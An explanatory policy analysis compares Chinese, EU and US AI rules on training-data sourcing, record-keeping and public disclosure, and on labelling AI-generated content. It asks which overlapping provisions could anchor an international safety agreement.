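# Where Chinese, EU and US AI rules say the same thing, and which overlaps could support a safety agreement

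## The three sets of rules and how to compare them

AI regulation is the law and official guidance on how companies build, offer and use artificial intelligence. The rules in China, the European Union and the United States differ in form as well as content. Chinese ministries write a separate rule for each kind of online service. The EU has one long statute that covers most uses of AI. The US federal government has no general AI law and works mainly through presidential orders to its own agencies. But all three deal with many of the same subjects: the data developers train models on, the marking of AI-generated content, discrimination, and checks on powerful models before release.

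Provisions in different jurisdictions sometimes put a similar duty, in similar words, on similar actors. This is called textual convergence. Such an overlap can become an anchor, meaning a basis in existing domestic rules on which governments could build an international commitment. A government that already imposes a duty at home gives up little by promising other governments that it will keep doing so. But this reasoning fails for a provision that has lapsed, does not apply yet, or binds nobody outside government, and there are important examples of each. The comparison therefore has to start with which provisions are in force in December 2026, and for whom.

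### China: one rule for each kind of service

China has no single AI law. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reported that the State Council (the country's cabinet) and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had announced plans to work towards one, but called the outcome uncertain. China instead regulates AI through a series of administrative rules, which rest on statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and bind companies directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online and generative AI services, took the lead on the four rules that matter most here.

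| Rule | Issued by | In force since | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation Provisions | CAC and three other bodies | 1 March 2022 | Services whose algorithms rank, select or recommend content, goods and work |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | CAC and two ministries | 10 January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, their technical suppliers and their users |
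| Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | CAC and six other bodies | 15 August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Labelling Measures | CAC and three other bodies | 1 September 2025 | Generative services, platforms that carry their output, app stores and users |

The categories overlap. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for software that produces or manipulates media. Deepfakes are the best-known example, but the term also covers most of what people now call generative AI. The Recommendation Provisions also count algorithms that generate content as "recommendation" algorithms. A company with a public chatbot can therefore fall under all four rules, and anyone who compares only the Interim Measures with the European statute will miss duties that the other three add.

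The Interim Measures apply only when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a model that a company or research institute develops and keeps in-house, however capable the model is.

The Chinese rules are short and general, and national standards supply the numbers. Standards with codes beginning GB are mandatory, while those beginning GB/T are only recommended. The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory and took effect on the same day as the Labelling Measures. The standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended and dates from November 2025. It covers, for example, how much training data a company should sample and how many test questions it should put to a model. This standard probably carries more weight than "recommended" suggests, because a company that wants its service to pass an official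 security assessment has good reason to test against it.

### The European Union: one statute in layers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024. As a regulation, it applies in every member state without needing national legislation. It binds "providers", wherever they are based, who put AI systems or models on the EU market, and "deployers", who use AI systems professionally. Chun and colleagues explain that it also covers systems outside the EU if people inside use the output, but exempts national security, research and purely personal use.

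The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, provide for human oversight and keep technical records. The third carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at generated content. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems.

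Alongside these levels, the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Chun and colleagues trace these rules to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which surprised European lawmakers while they were working on the Act. Every provider of such a model has documentation and copyright duties. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with these rules, and national authorities supervise most of the rest of the Act.

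In 2026 the EU changed the timetable. Parliament approved the amendment in a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release of 16 June, *AI Act* (2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports both dates and warns companies not to treat the law as a general pause.

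| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit |
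| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I, such as surgical robots |

The last three dates come from the amendment, which added the December 2026 ban and postponed both sets of high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, and says the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The transparency date did not move, although Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance publisher, reported before the law's adoption that some generative systems already on the market would get extra time. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), counts the December ban as two, one for intimate images and one for abuse material, while the Commission counts both as a single ninth practice.

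The delay affects any comparison with China. Most of the Act's detailed duties on data quality and bias are in its high-risk rules, which companies do not have to follow until December 2027, while the Chinese duties already apply.

### The United States: orders to officials

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines executive orders as directives from the president to officials within the executive branch. A president cannot use one to write a new law for private companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills by executive order, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. But a president can influence companies indirectly by telling an agency to use a power Congress has already granted, changing the terms of government purchases and grants, or inviting companies to cooperate. The next president can reverse all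 of these measures.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, shows the power and limits of the first route. It required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training runs and safety tests. The Defense Production Act of 1950 made this requirement binding. Without that statute, the government could only have requested the reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress.

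Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which put no duty on developers. It directed agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order, objected to "ideological bias" in AI systems, and gave White House advisers 180 days to produce an action plan for "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, targets state AI laws. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance hard, above all for start-ups. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list become ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection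 agency, had 90 days to explain when its statute overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Presidential advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety and some other subjects.

None of this repeals a state law. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, but a president's policy is not a federal law in that sense, and Congress had passed no preemption statute by the end of November 2026. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group which says neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. The FTC produced only a draft statement, on 1 July, more than three months after the order's deadline. The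 draft used Colorado's 2024 AI law as its example, but *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that this law was already gone. On 14 May, Colorado had replaced it with a narrower law based on giving people notice, before any court ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought.

Colorado had already postponed the law once, months before Trump signed the order, so federal pressure may not explain the state's retreat. That pressure also seems to have had little effect in other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

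Many of the binding American duties on AI developers come from state laws, some of which have influence well beyond their state. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the implementation of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. But the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and Congress could override their AI laws at any time, so a foreign government cannot treat California's law as a commitment by the United States. State laws are therefore useful only as a comparison in a study of possible agreements.

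Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, sets out the federal position on the most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. The order sets up an arrangement through which developers can give the government early access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Participation is voluntary, and a company that declines breaks no law. In the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

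The Trump administration may have more control over model releases in practice than Order 14409 gives it on paper. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a model's release, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the administration's current control depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, which would be a poor basis for a treaty commitment.

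The same goes for the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a sign that the US will stick to self-regulation. The commitment does set deadlines, the first of which requires the companies to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

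On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that this changes little in law. Agencies must use the new term in their letters, reports and websites, but statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are, and the new term covers whatever the old statutory definition covered. Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), but only Congress can enact one.

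The old US definition of AI is one of the closest textual matches between American and European law. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives it as a "machine-based system" that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The AI Act takes its definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and also describes a machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence physical or virtual environments. The American text requires objectives that humans have defined, while the European one also accepts implicit objectives. The two governments largely agree on what AI is, but not on what anyone has to do about it, and a shared definition does not help settle that.

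### Five questions to put to every provision

To find out whether two provisions impose the same duty, it helps to take each one apart in the same way.

1. Whom does it bind? It might be the developer of a model, the company that runs a service on top of it, a platform, a user, or only a government agency.
2. What triggers the duty? In China it is often the offer of a service to the public. In the EU it is often the use of a system or the capability of a model, and under Order 14409 it is a classified score.
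3. What must they do? Testing a model is a different duty from publishing the results.
4. Who checks? A regulator may inspect before release or only after a complaint, and some rules leave the checking to the company itself.
5. What follows a breach? The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. Order 14409 has no penalty at all.

Rules that use the same phrase can require different things, as "algorithmic discrimination" shows. Colorado's 2024 law used the phrase for a harm that developers and deployers of high-risk AI had to take reasonable care to prevent. Order 14365 puts it in quotation marks and cites it as an example of what is wrong with state regulation. The two texts also differ on the five questions. The Colorado law would have bound companies, and the state's attorney general would have enforced it. The order binds federal officials, who must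 challenge a state law when it conflicts with the president's policy.

### What published comparisons have counted

A search for shared words would have paired those two documents, and some published research works roughly that way. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a doctoral dissertation at the Lyceum of the Philippines University, collected official documents from 2017 to 2024 from the EU, the US and China, and technical standards from the IEEE, an engineers' association. Du sorted passages under six headings, such as ethical principles, regulatory approaches and risk management, and counted how often each theme came up. Under "global considerations", cross-border data flows made up 32.6% of the EU's mentions, and mechanisms for international cooperation made up 34.7% of the US's. Under "regulatory approaches", binding legislation made up 37.9% of China's mentions.

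These figures give some indication of what officials choose to write about, and Du can track how the emphasis changes over time, which isn't possible from the current law alone. They are much weaker evidence about duties. Each percentage is a share of one jurisdiction's own mentions, and the Chinese figure belongs to a different heading from the other two, so ranking the three would be misleading. Du also gives equal weight to a mention in the AI Act, under which companies can be fined, and one in China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which sets out national ambitions for the technology. And counting mentions doesn't separate demands from complaints, as with Colorado's phrase in Trump's order.

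Chun and colleagues instead read the laws one jurisdiction at a time. This gives far more detail about who has which duties, but it also leaves more room for error. For example, they wrongly list systems that produce deepfakes among the practices that the AI Act prohibits. The Commission's list of nine prohibited practices contains no general ban on deepfakes. They mostly fall under the transparency duties, so a company may make them if it marks them, and the ban that began in December 2026 covers only sexual material of the kinds described above. Someone who relied on the paper would conclude that the EU bans deepfakes while China only requires labels, when both require labels.

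Both works are dated. For US rules, Chun and colleagues relied on Order 14110 and SB 1047, a California bill then awaiting the governor's signature. The governor vetoed the bill, and Trump revoked the order within months. Du's documents stop in 2024, before any of the four Trump orders described here. A new count would also be harder, because since September 2026 federal agencies have been replacing the term a researcher would search for.

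## Training data: where it comes from and what must be disclosed

Training data is the text, images, sound and video that a model learns from. Developers take much of it from the public web, where a large part belongs to someone else or contains details about people who never agreed to its use. A law can require developers to obtain this material lawfully, keep records of it, and disclose what they used. Chinese and EU rules are much closer on record-keeping than on lawful sourcing or disclosure. The clause that lets Chinese inspectors ask about training data and the EU's list of what a developer must document may match more closely in wording than any other provisions in this comparison. US federal law has little comparable to either.

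### Obtaining data lawfully

Article 7 of China's Interim Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) covers both pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, and the later training that refines it. A company that offers generative AI to the public must use data and base models from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property. If the data includes personal information, the company needs the person's consent or another legal ground. It must also take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

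The regulator's draft of April 2023 was stricter than the final text (Library of Congress, 2023). It held providers responsible for the legitimacy of their sources and required them to guarantee that the data was true and accurate, which no one training on the open web could honestly do. The final text still requires lawful sources, but providers only have to try to make the data true and accurate.

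The AI Act has no general clause of this kind. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) leaves the lawfulness of collection to the EU's copyright and data protection laws. The Act's *Article 53* does require every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right. The policy must explain how the provider will find and respect those reservations. China's Article 7 has no such exception for copying, and it does not define what counts as an infringement.

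Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. China's national standard on generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), forbids companies to collect pages that an owner has closed off in this way. The European Commission's template asks providers to describe whether their crawlers respect the same file. The overlap is weak, however, because the Chinese standard (GB/T 45654-2025) is only recommended and the European template asks only for a description of the crawlers' behaviour.

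The Chinese standard is more detailed about the other ways of getting data. A company that uses open-source datasets must comply with their licences. If it buys data, it needs a contract and the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, and it must refuse data from a seller who cannot provide them. To train on what users type, it needs a record of their authorisation and must offer a way to opt out. If the opt-out is in a menu, opting out should take no more than four clicks.

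### What a Chinese corpus has to pass

The standard also limits "illegal and unhealthy" information in training data. It defines this information by 29 types of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of copyright and privacy. A company must sample every source before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not use the source. It must then filter all the remaining data.

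An appendix describes how an assessor can check the result.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the source checks | 10% of the records | No source above 5% collected or used |
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Content, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Collection records for data the company gathered itself | 1,000 items | A record for every item |
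| Data whose owners forbade collection | 100 of those 1,000 items | None |
| Personal information | 4,000 items from the whole corpus | Consent or another legal ground every time |

A hypothetical company has a corpus of 2 million texts. It scraped 1.2 million from 5,000 websites, took 600,000 from open-source datasets, and licensed 200,000 from a publisher. Each website counts as a separate source. The company samples 1,000 posts from a web forum and finds that 62 (6.2%) break the rules, so it must leave the forum out. A news site where 31 of 1,000 sampled pages (3.1%) break the rules can stay, subject to the second check. The standard does not set a size for these samples. An assessor would later pull about 500 of the company's source records to check whether it did all this.

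The assessor next checks the content by manually reviewing at least 4,000 texts, of which no more than 160 may be unacceptable. Software then checks at least 200,000 texts and may flag no more than 4,000. A corpus that only just passed the manual check could still contain around 80,000 unacceptable texts.

The hand sample of 4,000 texts is a sensible size, because it makes the estimate accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points whether the corpus holds 2 million texts or 2 billion. The check for forbidden data is much weaker. If 1% of the scraped texts came from pages that block crawlers, the corpus would contain 12,000 such texts, but a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time.

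The personal information check has the opposite problem, because a single failure fails the whole corpus. If one text in a thousand contained personal details that the company had no legal ground to use, the corpus would have less than a 2% chance of passing. Chinese privacy law allows reasonable use of information that is already public, so many scraped texts that contain personal details must be acceptable. Even so, few web corpora could pass if an assessor applied the check literally. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how fast they replace their models.

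Article 8 of the Interim Measures covers annotation, which means adding labels, ratings or example answers to data so that a model can learn from them. Companies must write clear, workable rules for annotation, check samples for accuracy and train their annotators. The standard also requires annotators to pass an assessment and bars them from reviewing tasks they labelled. When the annotation is meant to make the model's answers safer, the standard requires a reviewer to approve every item.

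The Chinese text of Article 8 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) does not contain the word "manual", and the standard expressly includes automatic annotation. The English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws, limits the article to "manual" tagging, which would seem to exempt a company that uses one AI model to label data for another.

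### Keeping records: Article 19 beside Annex XI

The same translation has a more serious error in Article 19, on inspections. It lists the "sources, models, types" of training data among the things a company must explain, but the second word in Chinese is 规模, which means "scale". With that corrected, the clause matches almost item by item Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists what a provider must include in its technical documentation.

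| | Article 19, Interim Measures | Annex XI, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Source of the training data | Provenance of the data, and how the provider obtained and selected it |
| Quantity | Scale | Number of data points |
| Kind | Type | Type, scope and main characteristics |
| Preparation | Annotation rules | Curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering |
| How the model works | Mechanisms of the algorithm | Design of the model and its training process, in neighbouring clauses |
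| Unsuitable data | No equivalent | Measures to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases |
| Secrecy | Inspectors must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets, under Articles 53(7) and 78 |

The disclosure requirements on the data's origin, quantity and type match so closely that one document could satisfy both regulators. The requirements on data preparation match less closely, because one covers annotation, which adds information to the data, and the other covers cleaning, which mostly removes it.

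The duties attached to these words differ more. Article 19 binds the company that runs a public service, and applies when officials inspect it. Annex XI binds the provider of the model, who must write the document in advance, keep it up to date and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. A Chinese company could in theory have no documentation until inspectors arrive, though this is risky because the standard requires collection records. But Article 19 also obliges the company to give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support, which could mean access to the data itself, while Annex XI requires only a description. Annex XI also allows some flexibility in the level of detail, because its opening words call for information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation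 Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*.

The AI Act has a gap that matters for China because many of the leading Chinese models have open weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the technical documentation in Annex XI if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. For Chinese open-weight models below that level, the EU can't rely on Annex XI, but China's Article 19 still covers anyone who offers them to the Chinese public as a service.

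Companies that build products on someone else's model get a shorter document. Annex XII, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, repeats the phrase about type, provenance and curation methods but leaves out the number of data points, so only regulators learn the quantity.

Article 10 of the AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems. Their providers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, and record where it came from. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements resemble the "accuracy" and "diversity" in China's Article 7, except that Article 10 ties them to the purpose of the system, which Article 7 does not. Data for a hiring tool, for example, has to represent the people who will apply, and the provider must examine it for bias. Under the 2026 amendment, providers don't have to comply with Article 10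 before December 2027.

### Telling the public

China has no counterpart to the EU's public summary. The standard requires companies to tell users about a service's limits, the personal information it collects, and the basics of the models and algorithms behind it. Companies give inspectors information about where their training data came from, but the standard does not require them to publish any of it.

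In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty applies to models placed on the market from 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

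On the European Commission template, the invented company would disclose the size of its corpus only as a broad range. At 1,000 tokens per text (a token is a word or part of one), the corpus has 2 billion tokens. The company would tick the box for "1 billion to 10 trillion", the top of which is 5,000 times the size of the corpus. For the scraped websites, it would have to name its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, which here means 500 sites. A small company would have to list only 250.

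The template requires a name and a link for any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, which here would be about 18,000 texts. The publisher's 200,000 texts would get almost no mention, because for licensed data the company must state only whether there was an agreement and whether it covered text, images or something else. The company would not have to disclose anywhere how much of the corpus was news and how much was fiction.

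### American customers and Californian readers

No general federal law requires American developers to document or publish their training data, but federal agencies can request information about it when they buy a model. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, on what agencies should obtain from companies that sell them large language models. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a model, system or data card (a short document on how the developer built and tested the product). Agencies may ask for more, including details of pre-training and later training, but they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

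A vendor could meet the minimum with a model card that says very little about where the data came from. A company that refuses to answer loses a contract but breaks no law. The government requests this documentation as a buyer, mainly to check products against its principles on political neutrality.

California's training data law, AB 2013, is much closer to the European summary. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI for public use in the state have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. It must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and the number of data points, which can be a range. Annex XI also uses the phrase "number of data points", so the wording matches well, though only with a state law. In California the figure goes to the public, while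 in the EU the exact figure goes to regulators.

### Similar words for different purposes

Chinese regulators ask about training data mainly to control what models tell people. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The keyword list that companies use to find risky content must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in this first group and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for copyright or privacy, though both are on its list of risks. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard on training data, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party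 rule.

The EU's summary is meant for people outside government. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights. The explanatory notice also lists data protection, research and competition. For example, a photographer who sees a website named in a summary can ask whether the developer copied the photographs on that site.

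These purposes lead to different ideas of good data. A Chinese assessor could pass a corpus of politically orthodox articles with a few copyright problems, while a European publisher might object to all of it. The purposes overlap on some illegal content. In the Commission's template, providers describe how they remove such content, especially child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, and the Chinese list also covers terrorism and pornography. Two governments could probably agree that developers should remove terrorist manuals and images of child abuse from training data. They could not agree on a general duty to remove "illegal content", because criticism of a ruling party is lawful in one place but not in the other.

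### What companies have published

Only the European and Californian rules produce documents that outsiders can read. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report searching for the European summaries in January 2026. They found five, including a Microsoft document not labelled as one, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each against 242 criteria and calculated two marks, one for "transparency" (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information was) and one for "usefulness" (how easily readers could obtain and understand it). Apertus, a Swiss public model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question about public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

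Enforcement seems to have changed the number of summaries more than their quality. By 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its powers, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had assessed 39. It comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. Most of the 39 got a C for transparency and something between C- and D for usefulness. The lab found no provider that had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for this. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers. This undermines the robots.txt rule, because website owners need a crawler's name to block it specifically.

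By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 other models that, in the lab's view, should have one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a C and a D+. The page also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

A low grade does not prove a breach, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more. A high grade can also mislead. Bria, an image company, got an A for usefulness partly because it trains only on licensed data, which the template has almost no questions about. The missing website lists are stronger evidence of a breach, because the template requires them.

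Chinese companies have begun to comply too. In August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December it also had summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, with grades between C+ and D. DeepSeek and MiniMax both helped to draft the Chinese standard, which requires collection records and contracts, so they know what such records should contain. DeepSeek's D+ on both scores therefore looks more like a choice about what to publish than ignorance of where its data came from. The American companies with similar grades have probably made the same choice.

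The result in California has been similar. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic stuck to the statute's phrase "high-level summary" and gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. Outsiders cannot assess what companies tell Chinese inspectors under Article 19, because the answers are confidential.

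### The trade secret objection

Companies have a serious reason to be vague about their training data. The choice and mixture of data strongly affect how good a model is, and a rival who knew them could save months of experiments. xAI made this argument when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025.

The Commission asks for different amounts of detail about different sources. Providers must name large public datasets, which are not secret, but can keep licensing deals and the exact data mixture almost entirely hidden. This is reasonable for most of the form, but it works less well for the list of websites. That list could show rivals where to look for data, but it could also show copyright holders whom to sue. The AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries did not mention the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. A provider's fear of being sued does not make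 its sources a trade secret, and the summary is meant to help people enforce their rights. Projects such as Apertus published more, but they are not a very useful comparison because a public research project has no training recipe to protect.

The objection is far weaker against Article 19 and Annex XI. Under both, companies give the sensitive details to officials who must by law keep them secret, so competitors don't see them. A company may still distrust the officials, especially foreign ones, but Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

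## Labelling AI-generated content

Labelling rules require companies to mark text, images, sound or video so that people or software can recognise it as AI-generated. China and the EU have written similar specifications for these marks, and a single video file could probably satisfy both. They differ more over who must label content. China requires online platforms to look for AI-generated content and label it, while the AI Act does not. US federal law has no general labelling requirement.

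To illustrate the differences, suppose a travel agency uses a text-to-video service to make a 30-second clip in which the mayor of a real city recommends its tours. The mayor has never heard of the agency. The agency downloads the clip and posts it on a video platform, where people watch it on their phones.

### The generator

In China, a company that runs an AI generator must add two kinds of label. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English text of the Labelling Measures, defines explicit labels as ones that users can clearly perceive, and implicit labels as ones in the file's data, where users will not easily notice them.

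Every file needs the implicit label. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lists services that could confuse or mislead the public, and these must also use the explicit label. The list includes chatbots that imitate people, voice cloning and face swapping, and ends with a catch-all for services that generate or significantly alter content. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a translation of the standard GB 45438-2025, gives text-to-video services as a typical case. The mayor clip therefore needs a visible label, as would a clip of a cartoon dragon.

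The standard requires a video's label to contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "generated" or "synthesised". The label must appear at an edge or corner of the opening frame and stay up for at least two seconds. The height of its text must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, which is 54 pixels on a phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels. For sound, the company can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

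Users can ask for a copy without the visible label. The company may supply one if its service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. The company must then keep logs for at least six months.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of the generator to mark its output in machine-readable form. The deployer, here the travel agency, is responsible for any visible label, which Article 50(4) requires only for deepfakes and some published text. The Act counts an AI-generated or altered image, sound or video as a deepfake if it resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It therefore requires a visible label for the agency's depiction of the mayor but not for the dragon.

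The EU also makes more exceptions than China. If a deepfake is part of an obviously satirical or artistic work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. China's Labelling Measures have neither exception. The EU's exemption for purely personal use is narrow. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, it does not cover someone who publicly posts a deepfake of a mayor. In China, Article 10 of the Measures requires all users who publish AI-generated content online to declare it.

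The European rule could still apply if the agency moved abroad. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover deployers outside the EU who foresee that people inside it will see the content. One of the guidelines' examples is posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the machine-readable marking requirement in Article 50(2). Deployers had no grace period, so from August an agency that used an older generator had to label its deepfakes even if the files carried no machine-readable mark. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Chinese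 Measures set no penalties of their own and refer to other laws.

Article 50(2) requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, but gives little detail on method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains what companies should do in practice. The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

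The US government also once had a plan for labelling, but it did not require private companies to label anything. Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025, told the Commerce Department to report on ways to authenticate content, trace its origin, watermark it and detect fakes. The department then had to write guidance, which the White House budget office would use to tell agencies how to label their official content.

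The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in November 2024. The report reviews metadata, watermarks and detectors, and is not binding. The instructions to agencies had not yet been issued when Trump revoked the order. Since then, federal policy has focused mostly on courts and victims. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a voluntary NIST benchmark for detecting deepfakes in legal evidence, and Congress has passed a law on intimate images.

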